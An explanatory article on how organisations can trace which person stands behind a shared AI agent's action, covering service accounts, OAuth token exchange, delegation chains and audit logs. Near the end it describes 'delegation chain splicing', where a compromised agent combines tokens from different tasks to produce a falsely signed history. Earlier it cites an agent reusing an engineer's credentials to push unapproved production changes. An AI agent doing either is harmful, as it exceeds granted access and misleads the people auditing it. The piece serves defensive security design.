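# Tracing which person stands behind an action when many people share one AI agent

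## What must be known to say who stands behind an agent's action?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes replies, an agent can also send an email, open a support ticket or delete a file. Teams increasingly share one agent, e.g. in a chat channel or a common codebase, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online identity. Several people then give instructions to the same software, which may act on the company's systems through a single account. If the agent does something harmful, the company will want to know which person was behind it, but the records may show only that the agent acted.

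*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent that takes in instructions, gathers further context from other resources, processes the results, possibly acts, and returns a response. The agent may repeat this loop many times, so a single instruction can lead to many actions. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget to get more clicks. Within seconds the agent carries out hundreds of separate operations, such as pausing campaigns, adjusting bids and transferring funds, none of which the analyst chose individually. With older software, a person clicks a button or fills in a form, and the record of that action is also a fairly clear record of what the person wanted.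 An agent has to infer what the person wanted from ordinary language, or from a scanned invoice or a forwarded email thread.

An agent reaches a database or a payroll system as other programs do, by sending requests over a network. Each request carries a credential, such as a password, key or token, which the service checks before it responds. The check consists of authentication, which establishes who is making the request, and authorization, which establishes what that party may do. A bank, for example, authenticates a customer at login and applies its authorization rules when the customer tries to move more than the daily limit. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds auditability, which means that all parties can inspect the claims and credentials involved and verify that nobody has altered them.

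A service can hardly decide what someone may do without some idea of who they are, but it may know very little about them. Many programs identify themselves with an API key, a fixed string sent with their requests. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post on identity for agents, points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or service that obtains it can use it. When an agent works for somebody, the service has to authenticate both the agent and the person. It also needs some evidence that the person meant to delegate the task.

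### Three people and one agent

Ana, Ben and Chloe work for the same company, Ben as a contractor, and share an operations agent in a team chat. The agent has one service account (an account that belongs to software rather than a person), which lets it do anything that any of the three can do.

| | Read logs | Open tickets | Change the database | Read salaries | Approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
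| Ana | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Chloe | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| The agent's service account | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

At 14:02 Ben asks the agent to clear out old customer tables. At 14:05 Ana tells it to hold all database changes until Monday. At 14:20 the agent deletes a table, and the database log records only the agent's name.

An investigator could start from the permissions, which point to Ana because she is the only one of the three people who may change the database. But Ana had told the agent to leave it alone. The chat points instead to Ben, because his message fits the deletion best. However, the chat does not establish that the agent was acting on Ben's message at 14:20 rather than, say, on a clean-up job that someone had scheduled months before. The investigator has two plausible explanations and no record that shows which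 is correct.

The service account's password or key is a shared credential, meaning one that an agent uses to act for several people. Similar arrangements are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures that put the share of organisations running agents on shared API keys at 45.6%, and the share treating agents as having their own identities at only 21.9%. The first figure probably includes some cases other than team chat, because several agents may share a key even when each has a single user.

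### Five questions inside "who did it?"

Part of the investigator's trouble is that "who did it?" runs together at least five questions.

The requester is the person whose instruction led to the deletion, and identifying them means finding the message that contained the instruction and who wrote it. Whose authority the agent used is a separate question, which depends on the permission that made the database accept the command. Ben could type anything into the chat, but Ben's own permissions would not have given access to the database. The agent had access through the service account's permission, which the company had granted before the conversation began. Ana, Ben, Chloe and the company are all principals of this agent, meaning people or organisations on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions carry some authority. They do not all have the same authority, and the database log does not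 record the difference.

An investigator also needs to know who approved the action. Some agents ask a human to confirm a risky step before taking it, and that person may not be the one who made the request. A recorded approval is good evidence that somebody clicked, but weaker evidence that they thought about what they were approving, because users who are asked for permission too often will learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving. NIST compares the problem to a known attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the victim accepts one out of weariness.

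The owner of an agent is the person who configures it, can change or revoke its permissions, and answers for its operation. These duties can be split among several parties. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a product for managing agent identities, "owners" look after configuration and credentials, while "sponsors" are accountable for the agent's purpose and decide whether the company still needs it. A manager may also be responsible for the agent within the company hierarchy. None of these roles requires the holder to have been in the chat at 14:02. Every agent identity must have a sponsor when it is created, and the sponsor can be a group. An owner is optional and can be another piece of software, so a company that looks up its agent's registered owner might find an automated management service, with the accountable humans listed under another role.

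The last thing to know is which software acted. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained weights), the agent as configured (its standing instructions and the tools it may use) and the workload (the particular process running at a given moment). Thousands of processes may run from the same configuration at once, and an account name in a log does not distinguish between them. If the key has leaked, the name does not even establish that the company's agent sent the command. Even when the exact process is known, Otsuka and colleagues note, a credential can show that a trusted process is connected but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

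The answers can be five different parties. In a variation of the story, an engineer in the IT department set up the agent, which posts a request for confirmation before it deletes the table, and Chloe taps "yes". Ben asked, the company's grant to the service account supplied the authority, Chloe approved, the engineer owns the agent, and a particular running process sent the command. Naming just one of these as "who did it" would be true but could mislead the reader. Chloe, for example, approved the change without having permission to make it.

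### How OAuth lets software act for a person

Services let software act for people long before agents existed, and a standard called OAuth is a common way to do this. OAuth is also the main authorization method in the Model Context Protocol, a widely adopted way to connect agents to outside tools.

Without something like OAuth, a person who wants one program to use another service for them has to hand over their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes several problems with this. The program has to store the password, it gets far more access than it needs, and the person can shut it out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other program too. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a short-lived digital pass that the program presents to the service with each request.

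Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a working draft meant to replace the 2012 standard, use the example of a person who lets a financial management service see their bank transactions. The person is the user. The financial service is the client, which is OAuth's word for the program that wants access. On the bank's side, a resource server holds the transactions and an authorization server issues tokens. In the usual case the exchange goes like this:

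1. The client sends the user to the authorization server.
2. The user logs in there and agrees to the access. The client never sees the password.
3. The authorization server gives the client a temporary code, and the client exchanges it for an access token.
4. The client presents the token to the resource server, which checks it and returns the transactions.

When an agent uses OAuth, the agent is the client. (The OAuth documents call the user the "resource owner". That is the person who can grant access to the data, and has nothing to do with the owner of an agent.)

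A token normally permits less than the user could do in person. Its scope, a label in the token, specifies which kinds of operation it allows. A client with a read-only scope, for example, can view the transactions but not change them. The operator of each authorization server defines the scopes, since OAuth does not prescribe any, and the resource server has to enforce them. Because a scope only distinguishes kinds of operation, a token with permission to change a database allows a deletion Ana had forbidden as well as one she wanted.

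Timing also matters because, as Hardt and colleagues explain, the authorization server applies the access rules when it creates a token. If the token states the permitted access, the resource server then only needs to check that the token is valid. If the operations agent had obtained a database token at 14:00, Ana's message at 14:05 would not have changed it, and the database would have had no reason to refuse it at 14:20.

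OAuth also allows a program to obtain access without a user taking part. Under the client credentials grant, the program authenticates as itself and receives a token for access that somebody arranged with the authorization server in advance. A service account like the one in the example can work this way. The exchange can be valid and still not identify a person, because no person took part in it. Hardt and colleagues also state explicitly that OAuth is a protocol for authorization, not authentication. A service that needs to know who the user is must add something else, such as OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth to authenticate users.

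### Impersonation and delegation

When an agent does act for a particular person, the service may or may not be able to distinguish the agent from the person. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard, calls these cases delegation and impersonation, and later work on agents has largely kept its definitions. In impersonation, the agent uses the person's credentials, or a token that identifies only the person, so within the limits of the token the service cannot distinguish the two. In delegation, the agent acts for the person as a separate party, and the service can identify both.

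A person may fully consent to being impersonated by an agent, and the token may limit the agent to a few operations or a single use. The problem comes later, when somebody reads the log. South reports that services often log an agent's request in a way that makes it indistinguishable from the user's own action. If the operations agent had impersonated Ana, the 14:20 entry would record Ana as having deleted the table. The entry would look complete, and Ana would have trouble disputing it.

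Jones and colleagues add that a party may also act directly on its own behalf, which is neither delegation nor impersonation. Judging by the database's records, this is what happened at 14:20, when the agent's account used its own permission. The log shows only the software, whereas under impersonation it would have shown only a person. Delegation alone shows both, which is why South wants it to replace impersonation. Even with delegation, the investigator would know for whom the agent was supposed to be acting, but would still have to find out whether that person had asked for this particular deletion.

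### What a trace of the deletion would have to show

There is no finished official guidance on this. Booth and colleagues list among their open questions how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorization, and they propose keeping track of where user prompts come from. The page for the project, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as soliciting comments, with no fixed closing date. (The NCCoE is NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses where the concept paper had "AI".)

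South and colleagues argue that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts on behalf of a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs. This covers much of what must be known when the agent is a personal assistant, but in the team chat no specific human is identified.

A good trace of the deletion at 14:20 would have to connect the command to the instruction that led to it. Ben's message came eighteen minutes earlier and is about the right subject, but that is only circumstantial evidence, and the trace would have to show that the agent was acting on his message. It would also have to include the message's instruction provenance, meaning who gave the instruction, through which channel, and how the company had checked that the person typing as Ben was Ben.

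The trace would also have to include Ana's instruction and show whether the agent had received it before 14:20. Ana's message did not cause the deletion, so a search for causes could easily miss it. But the case looks very different if the agent received the hold and went ahead anyway than if the message never reached the process doing the work. Ben wrote of "old customer tables", and somebody or something then decided that this table was one of them. If the agent made that choice, the trace should show it, since otherwise a reader will attribute to Ben a decision that Ben may never have made.

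The trace should identify the permission that the database accepted, who had granted it, and what the requester was personally allowed to do. In this case, the service account could delete tables but Ben could not. The trace should also show who owned the agent at the time, which configuration and running process sent the command, and what happened as a result, including which table the agent deleted. If someone approved the action, the trace needs their name and the exact action they saw when they approved it. If nobody did, the trace should record that explicitly, because an empty field could also mean that somebody approved the deletion and the system failed to record it.

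## How does the link to a person get lost when people share an agent?

The database recorded only the agent's name at 14:20 because of how the company had connected the agent to the database. A company can give a shared agent access to a service in four broad ways, and each would have left a different entry in the log. The comparison below assumes the agent was acting on Ben's message.

| How the agent gets access | What the database log shows at 14:20 | Main costs |
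|---|---|---|
| A service account that carries everyone's requests | The agent deleted the table | The entry names no person, and Ben can use permissions he does not have himself |
| One person's credentials, often the builder's | That person deleted the table | The entry may name someone who had nothing to do with it |
| The requester's own token, fetched when needed | Ben tried to delete the table and the database refused | Everyone has to sign in, and work stops when nobody is there to do so |
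| The agent's own identity, with the requester named beside it | The agent deleted the table for Ben, or tried to | The database has to accept and store two names |

A company rarely chooses one access method for the whole agent, since the agent may reach the database one way and the ticket system another.

### A shared service account

Claude Tag, Anthropic's AI agent for the workplace chat service Slack, is in public beta and works mostly through service accounts. An administrator creates an account for the agent in each connected system, and everyone in a channel gets the same access. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons for this design. Agents now keep working long after the person who asked has logged off, and when three engineers and a product manager are debugging together in one channel, no single person's permissions would always be the right ones to use.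 The design also keeps personal credentials out of the channel, so nobody can use the agent to get into a colleague's private documents.

The drawback is that Ben can have the table deleted even though the database would have refused him. Anthropic openly accepts that a channel member without access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's settings allow that. Anthropic also describes the audit trail as clean, because every action appears under an account that the security team already knows. The team can use the trail to check whether the agent did something, but not to find out who asked for it.

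For code, finding the requester is still fairly easy, since each pull request (a proposed change to the code) links back to the Slack thread it came from. For other services, Anthropic says, "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked." Customers on its Enterprise plan can read session transcripts, which contain the prompts and the agent's commands with their results. Administrators can also export a record of network requests, but a request may go through without being recorded, so a gap in the export does not prove that the agent did nothing.

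### One person's credentials

An agent can also run on the login of a single person, usually whoever built it. The default settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, allow an agent's "maker" to connect it to other services with their own credentials. Everyone who uses the agent then acts through the maker's account. If the IT engineer had built the operations agent this way, the database would have recorded the engineer as deleting the table, even if the engineer was on holiday.

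Microsoft warns mainly that a user may see data or take actions that only the maker's account permits. As with any impersonation, the log is also misleading, because it names the maker instead of the user. An entry with a bot's name would at least prompt a reader to ask who was behind the action.

Microsoft keeps a second log, in its compliance portal Purview, that can partly fix this. It records who talked to a Copilot Studio agent and when, along with an identifier for the transcript. It does not include the conversation's text, which Microsoft stores separately and a company can choose not to keep. Conversations on some channels are not logged. Users also need a Microsoft 365 licence for their conversations to be recorded, so a contractor like Ben might not appear in the log.

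When teams build and share OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT, the builder can have each person sign in to the connected apps with their own account. This is impossible when people use the agents in Slack, because Slack cannot pause a run while somebody logs in, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026). Every connection used there has to be shared, and the builder may well set it up with a personal account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* recommends a service account instead, and warns builders that other people may be able to trigger actions through their connection. OpenAI logs each run, what triggered it and each call to a connected app. The security overview lists these events but not the fields inside them, so a company would have to check whether the entry for a Slack run names the person who typed the request.

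Borrowed credentials also cause problems over time. Auth0's *Does Your Agent Want to See Other People?* (2026), an article from a login software company, describes an agent that handles outages with one engineer's stored token. Every repair is logged under that engineer's name, regardless of who was on call, and the company cannot cleanly revoke the token when the engineer leaves. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry group's paper, describes a more serious case in which an agent reuses an engineer's credentials to put unapproved changes into production. The logs show an identity that the engineer and the agent share, so nobody can tell which of them acted.

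### The requester's own token

Mattermost, a workplace chat platform, takes the opposite approach to Claude Tag. When someone mentions an agent in a channel, it stores that person's user ID with the conversation and uses their tokens to run the agent's tools. Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling* calls this person the initiator. Only the initiator can approve a tool call, and the server checks the ID of whoever clicks the button, so even an administrator cannot approve it for them. If the operations agent had worked this way, Ben could have approved the deletion, but the database would still have refused it.

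This looks like the best of the four for tracing a person, but it has several costs:

- Each person has to connect their own accounts, and two people who ask the same question may get different answers because their permissions differ.
- If the initiator goes home, a call that needs approval waits indefinitely.
- Some tools do not support individual tokens. Mattermost then uses whatever key an administrator configured, and the service sees only that key. A Slack agent from the data company Alation has a similar gap: Alation's *Security and permissions* describes it as trying the requester's database credentials and falling back on a shared service account.
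- The agent itself may disappear from the record. Glean's *Agent identity*, from a company that sells workplace search and agents, notes that an agent running on a user's tokens appears in connected systems as that user. This is the impersonation problem again, though at least with the right person's name.

Tokens also expire. In the system that Auth0's article describes, an agent investigates an outage, proposes a repair and waits, perhaps for hours, for an engineer to approve it. A token fetched before the wait could have expired by then, so the software fetches a new one only after the approval. If the engineer's stored login has expired too, the process stops a second time until the engineer signs in again.

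In the same system, the phrase "the requester's token" can be imprecise. A monitoring alert starts the investigation, the agent picks the change to undo, and the repair goes out under the name of the engineer who approved it, who may have requested nothing. Someone reading the code's history would need to know this convention to understand what the name means.

### The agent's identity with the requester named beside it

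GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, records both the agent and the person behind a change. When its Copilot coding agent commits a change, GitHub lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. The commit also includes a permanent link to the session log (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). The company-wide audit log has fields that mark the actor as an agent, identify the person who initiated the event, and, if the event came from an agent session, give the session's identifier. Administrators can view these events for the past 180 days (GitHub, *Audit log events for agents*).

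GitHub has an advantage here because it runs both the agent and the service the agent acts on. An outside database can identify the requester only if the agent's request includes their name in a form the database can check. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a token that identifies both the agent and the user. One of the two methods it describes requires customers to build a custom extension. The service receiving the token must also read and store both names, but many older systems have room for only one account name in a log entry.

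Some products put the second name in a different log. Glean lets a builder attach a service account to an agent. The agent then appears under its own name in connected systems, and Glean separately records which user or schedule started the run. The investigator can probably find Ben this way, but has to match an entry in Glean's log with one in the database's log. Recording Ben's name also doesn't limit what he can do. Glean's agent has the same permissions for everyone who may run it, so the deletion would have gone through even with Ben correctly recorded as the person who started the run.

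### How many organisations share credentials

The best 2026 figures come from a January online survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 43% of organisations rely on shared service accounts for their agents, 31% let agents operate under human users' identities, and 52% use workload identities, which belong to a particular piece of running software. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds from the same survey that 36% give an agent its own identity and 12% are unsure. The shares add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several arrangements.

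Aembit, which paid for the survey and helped write its questions, sells identity management for agents, so it had an interest in finding a problem. The 43% is close to the 45.6% for shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite, which is mildly reassuring. But neither figure counts agents that serve several people, because "shared" may equally mean that several programs use one account.

Another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, found that only 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to "a human or system" across all their environments. Tracing an action to a piece of software would count as a success, so at most 28% could trace every action to a person. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that four in ten companies had yet to work out how their agents log in.

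### Names that disappear before the agent uses any credential

Both arrangements that name the requester work only if the system can identify that person. When people share an agent, the agent's own software can lose the requester's identity well before the agent contacts the database.

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. Usually "system" marks the standing instructions, "user" marks what people write and "assistant" marks the model's replies. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that this format assumes one user. None of the interfaces they evaluated had separate roles for different people, so they had to put everyone's messages in the "user" role and add names as text, for example with a colon after each name or tags around each message.

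The chat platform knows which account posted a message because that person logged in. Once the software pastes the message into the "user" role, the only record of the sender is the word "Ben" and a colon, which anybody could have typed. With a simple labelling scheme, the model can't reliably tell a line Ben wrote that begins with "Ana:" from a real message from Ana. If the developers leave out the labels, the model has no names at all. When the model issues a command to delete a table, the command normally contains the table's name but no reference to any message.

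Developers can avoid this by preventing the model from supplying or altering the identity whose token the surrounding program uses. In the outage system from Auth0's article, that program looks up the on-call engineer in a database and takes the approver's identity from the approval itself. This works well when a particular person has to approve a particular step. It is harder when an agent has read twenty messages from five people and acts on some combination of them, because the program cannot determine which messages led to the action.

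When a scheduled job runs, there is no current requester to record. Anthropic explains that in Claude Tag's channels, typed and scheduled requests take the same path and reach the company's systems under the same accounts, so a connected service may be unable to tell them apart. The administrator's page does show who created each scheduled job, but that person may have set it up months ago for a purpose that has since changed, or may have left the company. OpenAI's workspace agents can also start when another program calls them. In that case the immediate requester is software, and the person is at least one step further back.

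Products that require a live person lose some of this automation. If an administrator forbids makers' credentials in Copilot Studio, agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in. Mattermost lets a specially marked automated post start an agent, but first removes every tool that would need a human's approval in a channel.

Summaries can lose names too. A model can take in only so much text at once, so developers of long-running agents often have the software replace older messages with a summary. By 14:10 the operations agent might have reduced its conversation to "The team wants old customer tables removed. Database changes are on hold until Monday." This describes the work fairly, but it attributes Ben's request to the whole team and no longer shows that the hold came from the one person allowed to change the database. An investigator can recover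 the names only if the system keeps the original messages. Stored memory carries a similar risk. OpenAI's workspace agents have a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT but one memory per channel in Slack, where notes from several people can end up together.

### Why matching timestamps often fails

The investigator might try to recover the link by comparing the chat log with the database log and picking the last message before the deletion. Whether this works depends on how long the agent took to act and how many other people were giving it instructions.

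Suppose that eight people share an agent and that each gives it three instructions an hour. Assume that the instructions arrive at random and independently of each other (a Poisson process), that the clocks of the two logs agree, and that the investigator cannot rule out any instruction by its content. The seven people other than the requester together give 21 instructions an hour. If the agent acts *t* hours after receiving the request, the expected number of their instructions in between is 21*t*, and the chance of none is e^(−21*t*).

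| Delay | Expected rival instructions | Chance of no rivals | Chance that the latest message is from the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.35 | 70% | 71% |
| 5 minutes | 1.75 | 17% | 24% |
| 20 minutes | 7 | 0.1% | 12.5% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because the requester may, by chance, also have sent the latest message. After 20 minutes, that coincidence accounts for nearly all of the 12.5%. An investigator who names the sender of the latest message will then be right one time in eight, which is no better than guessing at random.

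The assumptions are crude, and the content of messages can help a good deal. If only one instruction in ten could plausibly have led to a deletion, the expected number of rivals after 20 minutes falls to 0.7 and the chance of none rises to about 50%. But people tend to write in bursts when something has gone wrong, rather than at random, and several of them may well be asking for similar things about the same system. An investigator will do better than the table suggests on a quiet afternoon and probably worse during an outage, when the answer is more likely to matter.

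Small teams have this problem too. If Ana and Chloe each gave three instructions an hour, they would give 1.8 on average in the 18 minutes between Ben's message and the deletion, and the chance that they gave none would be about 17%. Even if they gave none, that would be weak evidence that Ben's message caused the deletion, because an earlier message or a scheduled job could also have caused it.

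### What carries over from shared human accounts

System administrators had a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. Unix and Linux machines have an all-powerful account called root that several people may need to use. If they all log in with root's password, the machine records their actions under root without identifying who took them.

One remedy is a program called sudo. An administrator logs in under their own name and uses sudo to run a single command as root, and sudo logs the command, who ran it, and when. But an administrator can also use sudo to open a root shell, where they can type any number of further commands, and by default sudo logs only the opening of the shell. A shared agent's log has a similar gap when it records who started a session but not who asked for each action within it.

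The Linux audit system closes much of this gap with a login ID. The system sets the ID when a person logs in, and every program the person starts inherits it, even if they switch accounts or run the program as root. If Ana logs in, becomes root and deletes a file, the record contains both root's ID and Ana's, provided the audit rules cover deletions.

For a shared agent, the login ID would be blank or misleading. Software that the machine starts automatically isn't tied to a login, so its ID is blank. If the IT engineer had started the agent by hand from a terminal, everything the agent did would carry the engineer's ID, including a deletion that Ben requested. The method works only if each running program belongs to one person's login, but a shared agent may serve Ana, Ben and Chloe from the same process within a few minutes.

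Regulators and standards bodies have also written rules about shared accounts. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a unique name or number for each user so that an organisation can track who did what. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, permits shared accounts only as an exception. Management must approve them, and the organisation must confirm each individual's identity before giving access and be able to attribute every action to an individual. NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, calls for organisations to identify users uniquely and link each identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users". One of its stricter controls requires people to authenticate individually before using a shared account.

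A company can apply some of this directly to agents. It can require each person to log in under their own name before instructing the agent, and record that name next to the agent's. It can also store the person's name where the program being monitored cannot change it, as Linux does.

Giving each person a unique ID is not enough. Ana, Ben and Chloe each had their own account in the team chat, but the deletion was still untraceable because nothing connected those accounts to the command that reached the database. With the older tools, people also typed the commands themselves. If Ana deletes a table through sudo, the log contains her name and the exact command she typed. Ben's message did not name a table, so an equivalent record would need both his message and the agent's command.

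## How can an OAuth token show whom an agent acts for?

The database can record that the agent was acting for Ben only if the agent's request includes Ben's name in a form the database can check. The access token is the obvious place for the name because the agent already sends a token with every request.

The token's scope cannot show whom the agent acts for, because it only limits which kinds of operation the agent can perform. If Ana asks the agent to delete a test table and Ben asks it to clear out old customer tables, both tasks need the same scope, such as "tables.delete". That scope does not identify a person or a message.

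A scope can also permit more than anybody intended. Jones and colleagues explain that when a program requests one token for several services, it is requesting every scope on its list at every one of those services. If the operations agent needs to read from the log store and delete from the database, and requests both at once, it is also requesting permission to delete logs.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

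The standard in which Jones and colleagues define delegation and impersonation is known by its number, RFC 8693. It describes how a program can trade the tokens it holds for a new one that suits a particular service. If the operations agent wanted to delete a table for Ben, the exchange would go like this:

1. The software that runs the agent finds a token that represents Ben, called the subject token. It would normally have one because Ben had signed in earlier.
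2. It adds a token that represents the agent, called the actor token.
3. It sends both to the authorization server, along with the service it wants to reach and the scope it wants.
4. The server checks that each token is valid and that company policy allows the exchange.
5. The server returns a new token, which the agent presents to the database.

The new token might contain the following:

```json
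{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://database.company.example",
  "exp": 1796134860,
  "scope": "tables.delete",
  "sub": "ben",
  "act": { "sub": "operations-agent" }
}
```

Each entry is called a claim, and the server's signature on the token certifies all of them. "iss" is the issuer, "aud" is the audience (the service that should accept the token), and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here equivalent to 14:21. The top-level "sub" is the subject, Ben, and "act" is the actor, the party using the token on Ben's behalf. The name inside "act" is also labelled "sub", so the two are easy to confuse.

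Ben isn't allowed to change the database, so this token should not let the agent delete the table. The authorization server could refuse to issue the token, or the database could look up Ben's permissions and refuse the command. RFC 8693 leaves this to the company. If neither system checks more than the token's scope, the deletion will go through, and Ben will be correctly recorded as the person behind it.

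The agent's name can be missing from the new token for two reasons. If the software sends only Ben's token, the result can only be impersonation, with a "sub" claim but no "act" claim. If it sends both Ben's token and the agent's, the authorization server still controls whether the new token names both parties. A company that wants delegation therefore has to configure its server to require it.

The exchange also happens only once, and the new token is not tied to the old ones afterwards. If the IT department revokes Ben's login at 14:10, any token the agent obtained before then will work until it expires, unless the company has built its own way to pass the revocation on. This matters much more if the token lasts a day than if it lasts a minute.

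### Adding a sub-agent

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose that the operations agent passes the deletion to a specialised clean-up agent. A second exchange then produces a token with these claims, leaving out the ones that work as before:

```json
{
  "sub": "ben",
  "act": {
    "sub": "cleanup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "operations-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, and those nested inside it identify earlier actors, with the earliest nested most deeply. Together with the subject, they form a delegation chain, the ordered list of parties through which authority passed from a person to whatever performed the action. In this example, the chain runs from Ben to the operations agent to the clean-up agent.

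Each entry in the chain identifies an actor but not the time or purpose of the handover. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a service sees only the final scope and cannot verify whether agents along the way narrowed or widened it. RFC 8693 also has few rules for building the chain. Binula, who was implementing the standard, had to ask the OAuth working group's mailing list whether to keep an actor that appears twice in the history.

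Under RFC 8693, the database must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow an operation. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". The database may refuse a deletion because it does not trust the clean-up agent, but not because the operations agent is one of the earlier actors.

Another optional claim, "may_act", states in advance who may act for a user. Ben's token can contain an entry such as `"may_act": { "sub": "operations-agent" }`, and the authorization server can then refuse if another agent tries to act for him. The claim is less useful for a shared agent than for a personal one, because the tokens of Ana, Ben and Chloe would all list the same operations agent. It would show that the agent was allowed to act for Ben, but not that Ben had asked for anything.

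### Chains that never happened

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a report the OAuth working group received in February 2026, describes how a token's history can be false even though every signature is valid. The authorization server checks the subject token and the actor token separately, and RFC 8693 does not require it to check that the two tokens come from the same task.

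Suppose the company also has a payroll agent that works only for Chloe. If a compromised agent presents a token from Ben's task together with the payroll agent's credential, the server will find both valid and may issue a token that shows the payroll agent acting for Ben. The server would then have signed a token implying that someone on Ben's side gave the payroll agent this work, when nobody did.

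This requires a compromised or malicious agent with valid tokens from two tasks, a server that does not compare them, and someone who later relies on the chain. The report rates the problem as critical where companies use the chain to make decisions or reconstruct events. The reporter developed the argument from the text of the standard with the help of AI models, and the report does not describe an attack on a running product. The closest real case it cites is a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, where a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer they came from. That service failed to validate a single token, so the case is at best related evidence.

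Under RFC 8693, services are not supposed to base access decisions on earlier actors, but according to the report, people will use the history in audits anyway, and a false history blames the wrong party. This seems right for tracing, since someone who reads the history after an incident is using it as "information". Trusting the authorization server, as OAuth requires, doesn't prevent a false history, because in this scenario the server is honest and follows the standard. The dishonest party is one of the agents, and a company may run hundreds of them.

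It is less clear when a chain counts as false. If the operations agent brings the payroll agent into Ben's task without permission and the payroll agent does the work, the handover was real but unauthorized. If another agent used the payroll agent's credential, the chain shows a handover that never happened. A company could prevent the first case with better policy, but to detect the second it needs some evidence from the payroll agent itself.

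A respondent on the mailing list agreed that there was a gap and suggested comparing two claims. The server would accept Ben's token only if its audience matched the subject of the actor token, so that nobody could combine a token addressed to the operations agent with the payroll agent's credential. A mandatory "may_act" check would do something similar. But the respondent pointed out that agents often choose their helpers while they work, so nobody can list them all beforehand, and listing every possible helper would make the tokens very large.

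To get around this, the reply proposed that the agent go back to the authorization server whenever it needs a helper. The server could apply a policy, such as allowing only highly trusted helpers, or send Ben a notification asking him to approve. It would then issue a token addressed to that helper. The reply did not settle whether matching the audience would be enough, or whether servers should make both checks.

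Both checks seem worth making, and together they would catch many mismatches between agents. But they compare only agents' identities, so a compromised helper on the list would pass. They also can't detect a mix-up between two tasks when the same agent is working on both, and a shared agent normally works on several tasks at once.

### What the proposed repairs would prove

Several proposals since early 2025 would make tokens better evidence of who did what. They differ mainly in who signs. The authorization server's signature shows that the server vouches for a statement, while an agent's signature shows that something with access to the agent's key took part. The payroll agent's case needs the second kind of evidence.

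In their paper on authenticated delegation, South and colleagues propose a separate delegation token. It refers to one token that identifies the user and another that identifies the agent, and it sets limits on what the agent may do. The delegation token clearly records that one person authorised one agent, but it deals mainly with the start of a delegation chain.

OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) is a proposed extension of OpenID Connect. It adds a list of handovers in which the audience of each step must match the subject of the next. The splicing report recommends this rule as a model for RFC 8693, yet it also lists OIDC-A's chain among the formats with the weakness. This is probably because matching names show only that the list is consistent, and someone who can invent one entry can invent two that match.

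#### A common format for the actor

The most modest of the OAuth proposals, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), standardises how tokens identify an actor. It requires each "act" claim to state which organisation's list of names the actor's name belongs to, since two companies may each have an "operations-agent". It also recommends labelling the type of actor, such as a service or an AI agent.

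McGuinness also warns against treating the client ID, which identifies the program registered with the authorization server, as the name of the actor, as many companies do. Several agents or running copies may share one registration, so the ID may not show which of them acted. The profile does not add any proof that a handover took place, and it lets each company decide how a person authorises a particular actor.

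#### Signed records of each handover

The proposal by Liu and colleagues would keep "act" and add a second claim with a fuller history of handovers between agents. The authorization server signs a record of each handover, which can include the two agents, the time, the limits that applied, and a short summary of the operation, such as an inventory check for a single item. A handover may narrow the scope but never widen it. The server can also ask the user to approve a handover before it happens.

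The agent that hands over the work may sign the record too, which would make it harder for that agent to deny the handover later. This signature does less against splicing, because the agent handing over the work may itself be compromised and would still sign. Ben does not sign any of these records. The "delegator" in this draft is always an agent, and the person appears only through a reference to the original authorisation.

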